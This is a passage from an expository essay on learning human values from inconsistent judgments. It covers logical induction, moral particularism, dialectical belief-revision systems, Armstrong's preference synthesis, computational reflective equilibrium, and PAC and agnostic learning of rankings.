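The learner's task also depends on how much of the target it has to recognise. Bazhenov, Fokina and San Mauro (2019), in *Learning Families of Algebraic Structures from Informant*, studied learners that must recognise the shape of a structure, whatever names its elements have. For example, one person's ranking of infinitely many options might have a worst option and ever better ones above it, while another's has a best option and ever worse ones below. A learner can tell these apart in the limit by checking whether the worst or the best option seen so far has kept its place for longer. But Bazhenov and colleagues proved that no infinite family of rankings without ties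 is learnable if every ranking has a different shape. Identification by enumeration does not help, because the options in each shape can be named in uncountably many ways.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

A trial-and-error procedure gives an answer but no indication of how much to trust it. Probabilities would help, but the usual laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally sure of both.

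Their alternative, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. A program called the deductive process, which might search for proofs from some axioms, releases a growing list of theorems day by day.
2. Each day the market gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
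3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can work out in polynomial time, which means that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems released so far true. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit on all these valuations while its possible gains grow without limit.

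A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. One that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day and make a certain profit of 50 cents on each share bought after the deductive process had released the theorem.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least $10 on every valuation consistent with it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in that market would measure only provability, so an unprovable sentence would be worth nothing, whereas a logical inductor can give it a positive probability.

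Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines them into one large trader. Each day it finds prices at which this trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. If orders could change abruptly, a sentence that means its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

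The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof will take far longer to appear. But these guarantees don't specify how soon prices become accurate. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

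If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, a logical inductor's price for it settles strictly between $0 and $1. For example, some programs run forever even though the axioms cannot prove that they do. When asked whether such a program halts, the simple trial-and-error procedure answers "no" from the start and is right. A logical inductor always gives some probability to the program halting, though the probability it gives to a halt within any time limit that a computer could calculate approaches zero.

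A system could use such a market to estimate moral verdicts that its principles do not obviously settle. But the deductive process is a program, so some list of axioms always captures what it releases. If a person's verdicts have no complete list of axioms, and the process releases only correct verdicts, the market's estimates for some of the remaining verdicts will stay uncertain forever.

The results on convergence and coherence also assume that the axioms are consistent. Take the father who forbids lies and demands praise for every present, and suppose the deductive process releases both of his rules and the fact that his children hate the jumper. From then on, no valuation makes all the released statements true. The definition of exploitation counts a trader's gains only on valuations that do, so no trader can exploit the market, and any prices meet the criterion. A learner with contradictory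 principles would have to revise them before the results applied.

### Can anyone write ethics down as a code?

Moral particularists, unlike generalists, deny that morality consists of general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* names Aristotle as a possible forefather of particularism, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says the view appeals to people because principles commonly have exceptions, and those exceptions often have exceptions too.

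John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a virtuous person's outlook cannot be codified. A kind person reliably sees what a situation calls for, but if she wrote her outlook down as rules, sooner or later applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong. McDowell did not think this made her judgments arbitrary. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argued that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, which no formula can replace.

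Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can count for an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may not be one if you stole the book from a library. A moral code could still include an exception for stolen books, so to rule out any such code, particularists must also claim that no finite set of such clauses would be enough. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes them as denying that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine.

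Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply with an argument about learning. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that others understand. Moral judgments also depend on descriptive facts, which can be stated without moral words. We may judge an act wrong because it breaks a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it led to many more deaths. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had nothing descriptive in common, a finite sample could not teach anyone to apply "right" to new cases. They conclude that competent speakers must be tracking a pattern, even if those speakers cannot state it.

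A particularist can reply that right acts form a pattern that only someone who already shares the moral point of view can see. In descriptive terms, the class of right acts would be shapeless. On this view, examples train a child's moral perception rather than supply data for a descriptive formula. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, finds no compelling argument in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case against shapelessness, so he regards this form of particularism as a live option.

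### A pattern without a rulebook

The judge's verdicts fit the view of Jackson, Pettit and Smith better than that of their particularist opponents, though they look like a compromise because they follow a learnable pattern that no list of axioms captures. The judge's standard is that a procedure is acceptable if and only if it ends, which is a one-line principle without exceptions. More generally, every limit computable set has a finite description, since the program that settles its questions in the limit describes it. The judge lacks only a method for deriving every verdict, whereas particularists deny that there is any exceptionless principle to apply.

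A set of acts with no finite description would be closer to what particularists have in mind. Such sets exist because sets of acts, like rankings of infinitely many options, outnumber finite descriptions. A learner whose hypotheses are finite descriptions could never describe such a set, which seems to favour Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

However, success from a few examples depends on which candidates the learner considers, as well as on the target. If children were disposed from the start towards a small number of moral outlooks, a few examples could be enough to select one, however irregular it was. McDowell's shared reactions could be such dispositions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that these dispositions belong to finite brains, so a complete description of a brain would also describe the pattern. A particularist could accept this, because such a description would be useless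 as a moral code and would explain how people react but not what makes an act right.

Finite brains also make it harder to see how human values could be non-axiomatizable. If a brain works like a computer, another computer could in principle reproduce every verdict a person would give within, say, an hour, and those verdicts could serve as axioms. Her values could be non-axiomatizable only if they went beyond what she would say by any fixed time. For example, they might be the verdicts she would settle on if she could reflect forever, with as much memory as she needed. Limit computability fits this idea well, since she could change her mind about a broken promise several times before reaching her final view. But nobody knows whether a person's reflection on hard cases would ever settle, and if it didn't, a learner would have no final verdict to find.

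## Repairing contradictory value statements by trial and error

A learner given contradictory rules, such as the father's rules about lies and presents, has to give something up, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. In the 1970s the logicians Roberto Magari and Robert Jeroslow described reasoners that accept statements provisionally and retract some of them when problems arise. They had mathematicians in mind, but their methods apply to any statements from which a program can draw consequences.

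### Magari's dialectical systems

A dialectical system has a list of statements in a fixed order and a program that draws consequences from them. The program works gradually, so a contradiction may come to light long after the system accepted the statements that cause it. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, give a version that repeats these steps forever:

1. Search a little further than before for consequences of the accepted statements.
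2. If the search has found no contradiction, accept the next statement on the list.
3. If it has found one, take the shortest run of accepted statements, counting from the top of the list, that produces a contradiction. Drop the last statement in that run, and put everything below it back in the queue.

The order acts as a ranking of entrenchment, which in belief revision theory means how reluctant someone is to give up a belief. When statements conflict, the system drops the least entrenched one.

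Suppose a voter makes three statements about her town:

- T: The town should not raise taxes.
- S: The town should spend more on its schools.
- B: The town should not borrow.

The town has nothing else to cut, so it can pay for the schools only by raising taxes or borrowing. The town can satisfy any two of her statements, but not all three. It can satisfy T and S by borrowing, S and B by raising taxes, and T and B by leaving the schools as they are.

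Which statement the system drops depends on the order in which the voter makes the same three statements. With the order T, S, B, the system accepts each statement in turn and then discovers the contradiction. T and S are consistent, so the shortest contradictory run is all three statements. The system drops B, and the town borrows. With the order B, S, T, it drops T, and the town raises taxes. With the order T, B, S, it drops S, and the schools get nothing.

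The system can accept a statement again after dropping it. In the earlier example with the order T, S, B, an old law might let the town spend more on schools only if it raises taxes, and the search might take a long time to find that law. When it does, the system detects that T and S conflict even without B, so it drops S and puts B back in the queue. It then accepts B again because B is compatible with T.

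### What survives in the long run

The limiting belief set contains every statement that the system accepts at some stage and never drops again. If the background facts are consistent, the system eventually either keeps or drops each statement for good. We can represent the statements as a row of digits, with 1 for each statement the system has dropped and 0 for every other. Each drop changes a 0 to a 1 and resets every digit to its right to 0, so the row, read as a binary number, increases each time. The first n statements can therefore lead to at most 2ⁿ − 1 drops, which is seven for the first three statements.

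In *Trial and Error Mathematics*, Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018) credit Magari with proving that these sets are limit computable. The sets are also consistent, because any contradiction in the limiting belief set would follow from finitely many of its statements, so the search would eventually find it and the system would drop one of those statements.

The set is also closed under consequence, meaning that it contains every statement on the list that follows from its members. If the system had permanently dropped such a statement, the statement must have contradicted the surviving statements above it. But the survivors already imply the statement, so they would have contradicted one another, which is impossible because they are consistent.

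If value statements are in a language rich enough to express arithmetic, there is no general way to certify at a finite stage that the accepted ones are consistent. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a trial-and-error procedure that first answers "consistent" and changes its answer if it finds a proof of a contradiction. As with "does not halt", the first answer always remains open to revision. The voter's statements can be certified as consistent or inconsistent because someone can check every combination of taxing, borrowing and spending.

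Jeroslow's experimental logics (1975) don't specify how the reasoner should revise its statements. They require only a mechanical rule that determines which statements the reasoner accepts at each time. Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π30 theories*, calls a statement recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many times, and stable if the reasoner accepts it at all but finitely many. For example, if someone who lived forever resolved every January to give up meat and dropped the resolution every February, the resolution would be recurring but not stable. An experimental logic is convergent if every recurring statement is stable. Jeroslow proved that the convergent logics produce exactly the limit computable sets.

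A consistent result can still be wrong. Godziszewski restates Jeroslow's theorem that any consistent, convergent logic containing the standard axioms of arithmetic and all their consequences must miss some truth equivalent to "this program never halts". Amidei and colleagues show that if a dialectical system's list contains every sentence and its consequences obey classical logic, then for each sentence the system ends up accepting either it or its negation. If such a system includes arithmetic, it must therefore accept the false negation of the truth it misses.

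This completeness is a drawback for values too, because such a system never leaves a question open. If nothing higher on the list settles whether zoos are acceptable, the system adopts whichever answer is listed first, even if the person has no view.

### Replacing a statement instead of dropping it

People often amend a principle when they find an exception to it. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) added this kind of revision to Magari's model. In Andrews and San Mauro's example, 2 is a counterexample to "all prime numbers are odd", so the system replaces the statement with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". The father could similarly replace "never lie" with "never lie except about presents". A function chosen in advance supplies each replacement and never leads back to a statement the system has already tried in that place.

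With replacement, a system can fail to settle. The father's new rule might meet a counterexample about surprise parties, the next rule one about bedtime stories, and so on forever. Each change sends everything lower on the list back to the queue, so no lower place ever settles either. Amidei and colleagues prove that the system then keeps only the consequences of the finitely many statements above the place that keeps changing. If moral exceptions never ran out, as some particularists suspect, a system that put "never lie" first would learn almost nothing. There is also no general procedure for determining in advance whether a system will settle.

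Systems that only drop statements are the weakest of the three types. A system that only replaces statements can imitate them by replacing each statement they would drop with a harmless truth, such as "1 = 1", and it can also reach some limiting belief sets that they cannot. Andrews and San Mauro proved that a mixed system, which drops statements after contradictions and replaces them after counterexamples, can reach sets that no replacement-only system can.

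Their proof constructs a mixed system that differs from every replacement-only rival. Against one rival, they use three statements x, y and z, which both systems initially list in that order, and choose z as the mixed system's replacement for x. They then check what the rival would put in place of x:

1. If the rival would use z, they make x contradictory, so that the mixed system drops it. This leaves y above z in the mixed system. If the rival also removes x, it has z above y.
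2. If the rival would use anything else, they produce a counterexample to x, so that the mixed system replaces it with z. The mixed system now has z above y, and the rival has y above z.

Suppose the mixed system has y above z. Andrews and San Mauro make y and z contradict each other, so the mixed system drops z. The rival can match this only by finding a counterexample to z. After it does, they make y contradictory by itself. The mixed system then drops y and takes z back, but the rival cannot take z back without removing something that the mixed system still accepts. The two limiting belief sets therefore differ. To deal with all rivals, the proof runs one such strategy for each and lets the strategies for earlier rivals interrupt those for later ones. Each strategy is interrupted only finitely many times.

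"Stronger" here means able to reach more sets, not necessarily better ones. The ranking also depends on the logic. Amidei and colleagues found that when the systems follow classical logic and settle, mixed systems reach only the same sets as systems that just drop statements, while replacement-only systems reach more. In this setting, a mixed system eventually accepts that there are no counterexamples. Any later counterexample then counts as a contradiction, so the system stops replacing statements.

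### Where the order comes from

Dialectical systems turn contradictory statements into a consistent set, but the order of entrenchment comes from outside the data. Nothing the voter said favours borrowing over raising taxes or neglecting the schools. If a designer listed the voter's statements in the order she happened to make them, that order would determine which of these options the system chose.

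Amidei and colleagues quote a suggestion by Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, two of the founders of belief revision theory, that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, meaning harder to give up. On this view, a person would give up an accidental generalisation before a law of nature. Applied to values, this would mean giving up verdicts on particular cases before broad principles, but McDowell's virtuous person would often give up the principle first.

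The designer could also ask the voter what she would give up first. This would add the missing data, but her answers could be circular if she would give up B to keep S, S to keep T, and T to keep B. Amidei and colleagues mention weighting each statement instead and keeping the consistent set with the greatest total weight. If the voter's statements all had the same weight, the three possible pairs would tie.

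### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to take the weights from the person herself. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. People supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis, and the AI does most of the inference.

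The AI would start with a person's partial preferences. These are judgments in her own mental model that compare situations in one respect while holding the rest fixed, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". The AI would estimate how strongly she holds each one, extend it to new situations, put them all on a common scale and add them up. Her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences, would raise or lower the weights. For example, wanting to be more generous would increase the weight of her generous impulses.

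Suppose the voter's weights are 3 for T, 4 for S and 2 for B. Borrowing satisfies T and S and scores 7, compared with 6 for raising taxes and 5 for leaving the schools alone. If she also wishes she cared more about the people who will repay the town's debts, and that wish doubles B's weight, raising taxes wins 8 to 7. All three of her original preferences still count. In the comments on his essay *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says he would keep even an overruled preference at a very low weight, because once a system starts discarding preferences, it is hard to know where it will stop.

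The designer still has to choose the common scale and how far a meta-preference can shift a weight. Armstrong accepted this and thought the process constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. He had no full solution for meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as the simple meta-preference that all simple meta-preferences should count for less. People might also reject the result because a machine had told them what they really wanted. After applying the method to an invented agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suspected there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

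A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* doubts that anyone could find the partial preferences. Behaviour alone does not identify a person's values, and the commenter thinks the same problem applies to processes in the brain. When I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model of you that includes judgments of better and worse, and an observer needs further assumptions to tell that those judgments are not mine. Armstrong replies that looking at internal processes at least provides more information, since two algorithms can behave identically but evaluate outcomes differently. He concedes that the neuroscience is still mostly science fiction. The commenter nevertheless calls the approach the most promising one for value learning at the time.

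### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a method for repairing conflicting moral views, called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her existing commitments, looks for principles that fit them, and then adjusts the two to each other until they agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024) write in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and that John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics.

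Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a model that a computer can run. It has a finite pool of sentences and fixed rules about which sentences imply which. At any time the person has a set of commitments, which may contain hidden contradictions, and a theory, which may not. The model scores this state on three measures:

- Account is higher the more closely the theory's consequences match the commitments.
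- Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles in the theory and c is the number of sentences that the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness is 1 − (m/n)², where m is the number of initial commitments that the person has given up or reversed and n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

The total score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 in the main examples. The model alternates between finding the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory. It stops when neither step changes anything. It always stops eventually, because each change raises the score and a finite pool allows only finitely many states.

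The examples use seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. A person who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5 has contradictory commitments, because 2 rules out 4. The model drops 2 and adopts 1 as its only principle, which accounts for her other three commitments. It does this without an order of entrenchment, because 2 fits less well with the rest.

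The pull towards simple theories can also overturn views that were consistent from the start. If someone begins with commitments 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the model leads her to a theory with either 1 or 2 as its only principle, depending on a random choice. If it is 2, she ends up with no view on 3 and denies 4. On the formulas above, this state scores about 0.99, compared with 0.82 for keeping all five commitments as separate principles. Keeping them would score higher only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

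Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88%. The procedure is therefore good at maximising its own score, but that score depends on weights that they leave unsettled. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and in the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. If each person may choose her own weights, people get little definite guidance from the method.

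Agreement between people is even harder to reach. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

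## Learning the best approximation when nothing fits exactly

Dialectical systems and reflective equilibrium remove the contradictions from a person's statements. A learner can instead keep the contradictions and look for the hypothesis that disagrees with the data least often. With this approach, unlike identification in the limit, we can know in advance how many examples are enough to come close to the best hypothesis in the class.

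### Probably approximately correct learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the standard now called PAC learning. In its usual form, the learner sees labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution it does not know. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from that distribution. A class is PAC learnable if, for every target in the class and every distribution, the same learner can take any ε and δ above zero and return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The number of examples it needs must be finite and can depend on ε and δ, but not on the target or the distribution. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time.

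His original version was stricter, because the hypothesis could wrongly answer "no" in a small share of cases but could never wrongly answer "yes". Suppose a person accepts an act exactly when it meets certain conditions on ten yes-or-no features, such as being legal or causing no pain. The learner sees only acts that she accepts. It starts with a rule that nothing can satisfy, which requires every feature to be both present and absent, and then drops each condition that an accepted act breaks. Accepted acts never break her real conditions, so the learner keeps all of them and never approves an act she would reject.

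Valiant also bounds the number of examples needed. As long as the rule still rejects more than one in 20 of the acts she accepts, each new example has at least a one in 20 chance of removing another condition, and there are only 20 conditions to remove. In general, if there are at most S conditions to remove and ε and δ both equal 1/h, then 2h(S + ln h) examples are enough. With S and h both equal to 20, that is about 920.

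In Gold's model, a learner can stay wrong for as long as it hasn't seen an acceptable act, even if that act is rare. In PAC learning, a rare act hardly affects the learner's error, because the distribution that supplies the examples also determines how much each mistake counts. This makes learning easier, but it works badly for values that guide rare and important decisions. A person may decide only once whether to end a parent's life support, and a learner could get that decision wrong and still have a tiny error.

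### Without a correct hypothesis

PAC learning in this form mainly assumes realizability, meaning that some hypothesis matches the target exactly. A cyclic preference violates this assumption when the hypotheses are rankings. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, developed a version that assumes almost nothing about the target. They called it "agnostic" because the designer does not assume that the data have a simple explanation.

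Their learner has to match a benchmark they call the touchstone class. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error exceeds that of the best member of the class by at most ε. The learner may choose its answer from a larger class than the touchstone. For example, a designer could ask it to do as well as the best ranking but allow it to answer with a cyclic pattern.

The labels can also be partly random, so the definition covers someone who answers the same question differently on different days. Kearns and colleagues still assumed that the examples are independent.

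### How many comparisons are enough

Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways without ties. Suppose each example consists of a randomly chosen pair of options and the person's choice between them, and that ε and δ are both 0.05.

If her choices follow a ranking, the learner can return any ranking that agrees with every answer so far. A ranking with error above ε agrees with n independent answers with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So if the class has |H| members, the probability that any ranking with error above ε agrees with all n answers is less than |H|e^(−εn). This falls below δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. *Lecture 3* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives this bound for any finite class. For the ten options, the bound is about 360 comparisons.

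In the agnostic setting, the learner can't reject a ranking for a single wrong answer, because the best ranking may be wrong too. It instead returns the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers. The guarantee for this method takes four steps:

1. Take one ranking and compare its true error with its share of wrong answers in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
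2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for any ranking in the class is at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2).
3. If it happens for none of them, the ranking with the fewest wrong answers has an excess error of at most ε. Its true error is at most ε/2 above its observed error, which is no higher than that of the truly best ranking, which in turn is at most ε/2 above the floor.
4. The probability in step 2 is at most δ once n reaches 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

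For the ten options, this gives about 15,000 comparisons. The learner needs more data than in the realizable case because it can't rule out a ranking after one error and has to distinguish rankings that are wrong, say, 33% and 38% of the time. Halving ε doubles the realizable bound but quadruples the agnostic one.

These numbers are sufficient but often much larger than necessary. If the person's answers never varied, a learner that could choose its questions would need to ask only one question about each of the 45 pairs. The bound of 15,000 is larger because it has to hold for answers that vary and for any distribution over the pairs.

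Learning with the larger class of all 35 trillion patterns of answers takes surprisingly few comparisons here. If the person answers the same comparison the same way every time, this class contains her exact pattern, even if it is full of cycles, and the realizable bound applies. About 680 random comparisons are then enough to predict 95% of her choices. Even with 15,000 comparisons, the learner that returns a ranking is guaranteed only to come within five percentage points of the lowest error any ranking can achieve, which might itself be high.

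### VC dimension

Counting hypotheses can't measure how hard an infinite class is to learn, and it overstates the difficulty when many hypotheses give similar answers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced another measure, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of yes-or-no questions that the hypotheses in a class can answer in every possible combination.

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains the VC dimension through a theorist, Alice, who wants to convince a sceptical editor, Bob. Alice can pick the questions in her experiment but can't control how people answer them. If every possible set of answers to her questionnaire fits some preference that her theory allows, the experiment could never have refuted the theory, so it gives Bob no reason to be convinced. The VC dimension is the length of the longest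 questionnaire of this kind.

For rankings of N options, the longest questionnaire of pairwise comparisons for which every possible set of answers fits some ranking has N − 1 questions. One such questionnaire compares a single option with each of the others. Some ranking always fits the answers, because the options that beat the first can go above it and the rest below. Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, shows why a longer questionnaire can't work. If lines join the options in each of N different pairs, some of the lines form a closed loop. The answers could then prefer each option to the next all the way around the loop, and no ranking would fit them.

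The class of all patterns of answers can fit any set of answers, so its VC dimension is the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2. With three options, the VC dimension is 2 for rankings and 3 for all patterns, because answers about two pairs always fit some ranking, but answers about all three can form a cycle. With ten options, the dimensions are 9 and 45.

For a class with VC dimension d, the number of examples that guarantees an excess error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is proportional to

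(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every distribution. The data needed to learn rankings therefore grow in proportion to the number of options, while the data needed to learn arbitrary patterns grow with the square of that number. For 1,000 options the dimensions are 999 and 499,500, so allowing every cyclic pattern multiplies the main term by 500.

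If there are infinitely many options, even rational preferences have infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique's proof uses a questionnaire in which no option appears twice. However long the questionnaire is, any set of answers fits some ranking, so no finite number of comparisons is enough to learn every rational preference under every distribution. Additional structure can make the dimension finite. For example, if a person scores each restaurant by a weighted sum of five features, such as price and distance, the dimension is at most five for any number of restaurants.

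A ranking with a low error can still have many options far from their correct places. Ailon relates the number of pairs in the wrong order to how far the options are from those places. If 5% of the pairs in a ranking of 1,000 options are in the wrong order, the options are on average between 25 and 50 places from where they belong.

### The error that remains

More data reduces the excess error but not the error floor. In the running example of a circular preference, the floor for rankings is one third, so a learner that returns a ranking will still be wrong at least a third of the time after 15 million comparisons.

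The lowest error a ranking can achieve is higher in the noisy version, where the person makes each choice in the cycle with probability two thirds. The best rankings then have an error of one third on two of the questions and two thirds on the other, for an average of 4/9, or about 44%. A learner that knew the cycle would still be wrong 33% of the time because her choices vary, and no predictor could do better. The other 11 percentage points come from restricting the learner to rankings.

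With more options, the floor on errors depends on how many of their triples form cycles. Every ranking gets at least one pair wrong in each cyclic triple, so if a set of choices contains 100 cyclic triples and no two share a pair, every ranking makes at least 100 errors. If triples do share pairs, we can give each triple a weight, with the weights of the triples containing any one pair adding up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is never more than the number of errors the best ranking makes, and Ailon uses an earlier theorem that it is at least a third of that number. The cycles therefore determine the floor to within a factor of three.

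The floor can never exceed one half, because if a ranking is wrong on more than half of the pairs, its reverse is wrong on less than half. But the floor can come very close to one half. Suppose a person decides between each pair of options by a coin flip and sticks to the results. Any given ranking is probably wrong on roughly half of the pairs, though with so many rankings, one might fit well by luck. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 95%, even the best ranking of 100 options is wrong on at least 30% of the pairs. For 1,000 options the figure is 42%, and for 10,000 it is 47%.

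This can happen even when the choices aren't random. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* uses a pattern based on square numbers. The options are numbered from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Option i beats option j if i − j differs from some square number by a multiple of p. When p is 3, this is the circular preference: 1 beats 0, 2 beats 1, and 0 beats 2. Any ranking gets at most p^(3/2) log₂(2p) more pairs right than wrong. As p grows, this margin becomes a negligible share of all the pairs, so the floor approaches one half. A learner whose hypotheses included this short rule could predict every choice.

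The agnostic guarantee means little when even the best ranking has such a high error rate. If the best ranking misorders roughly 47% of the pairs, the worst ranking, which is its reverse, misorders roughly 53%. A learner could therefore ignore the data, return any ranking, and have an excess error of at most about six percentage points.

### Finding the best ranking

A learner with enough comparisons still has to compute which ranking fits them best. Kearns and colleagues proved that, for classes whose VC dimension does not grow too fast, efficient agnostic learning is equivalent to efficiently finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements on any given list of m answers. An agnostic learner can find that hypothesis if it is trained on random draws from the list and its excess error is required to be below 1/m. Each disagreement beyond the minimum would add 1/m to the error, so the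 learner has to reach the minimum to meet this requirement.

For rankings, computer scientists call this task the minimum feedback arc set problem. An arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each pair, and the goal is to find the smallest set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle. If every pair has exactly one arrow, the diagram is a tournament. In *How to rank with few errors*, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) compare the problem to ranking chess players who have all played each other so that as few results as possible are upsets.

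Alon proved that the problem is NP-hard for tournaments, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo gave another proof in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*. Alon starts from diagrams in which some pairs have no arrow, where the problem was already known to be hard. He replaces each option with a large group of copies and fills in the missing arrows using the pattern of square numbers. All rankings fit the added arrows about equally badly, so the best ranking of the resulting tournament reveals the best ranking of the original options.

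Small cases are easy in practice, since a computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten options. For larger ones there are good approximations:

- Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that simply sorting the options by their number of wins produces at most five times as many errors as the best ranking.
- Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's algorithm comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest possible errors, for any fixed ε above zero, in polynomial time. It starts with a reasonably good ranking and keeps improving it, either by moving one option to a new place or by reordering a run of neighbouring options.
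- Alon notes that polynomial-time methods can also find a ranking with at most εN² more errors than the best.

The agnostic standard requires the last of these, because excess error is a share of all pairs. NP-hardness therefore does not prevent a learner from reaching a fixed excess error such as 0.05, although computing time rises steeply as ε shrinks. The multiplicative guarantees are more useful when the floor is low. An error of five times the floor is still a good ranking if the floor is 1%, but if the floor is one third, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

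Ailon's algorithm finds a ranking within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest possible errors without seeing most of the answers. It chooses its questions based on earlier answers and uses them to sort the options into an ordered series of blocks. Keeping the blocks in this order reduces accuracy only slightly. Inside the larger blocks, the choices are on average so inconsistent that every ranking makes many errors. A random sample of questions is therefore enough to find a ranking that is nearly as good as the best one. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of options.

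Other classes can be harder to learn. The rule made of conditions on ten features belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently when some rule in the class is exactly right. Kearns and colleagues give evidence that no efficient learner exists for this class in the agnostic setting. Valiant pointed out that some rules are easy to follow but infeasible to learn, even in the realizable setting. For example, if a cipher is secure, someone who sees many messages and their encryptions can't work out a program that encrypts new ones.

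Insisting on a ranking can also slow learning when the person is perfectly rational. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, by Alon, Moran and Moran, a learner proposes an order for N restaurants in each round, and the user points out one pair in the wrong order. Up to k of these corrections can be false. A learner that always has to propose a ranking may need a number of rounds proportional to N log N + Nk, so each false correction can add about N rounds. If the learner can predict each pair separately, the total is proportional to N log N + k.

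The faster learner gives every possible ranking a weight of 1 and predicts which option the user prefers in each pair by weighted majority. After a correction, it halves the weight of every ranking that agreed with its mistaken prediction. Each correction removes at least a quarter of the total weight, but the true ranking loses weight only when the correction is false. With ten restaurants and five false corrections, the learner receives at most 64 corrections. While it learns, its predictions can form a cycle, as a majority of three criteria can, even though the user's preference is a ranking.

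### Predicting any pattern of choice

A learner that only has to predict choices doesn't need to produce a ranking. In the noisy version of the running example, it can count the answers to each of the three questions and predict the more common answer. Its error will approach 1/3, the lowest any predictor can achieve, while the best ranking has an error of 4/9.

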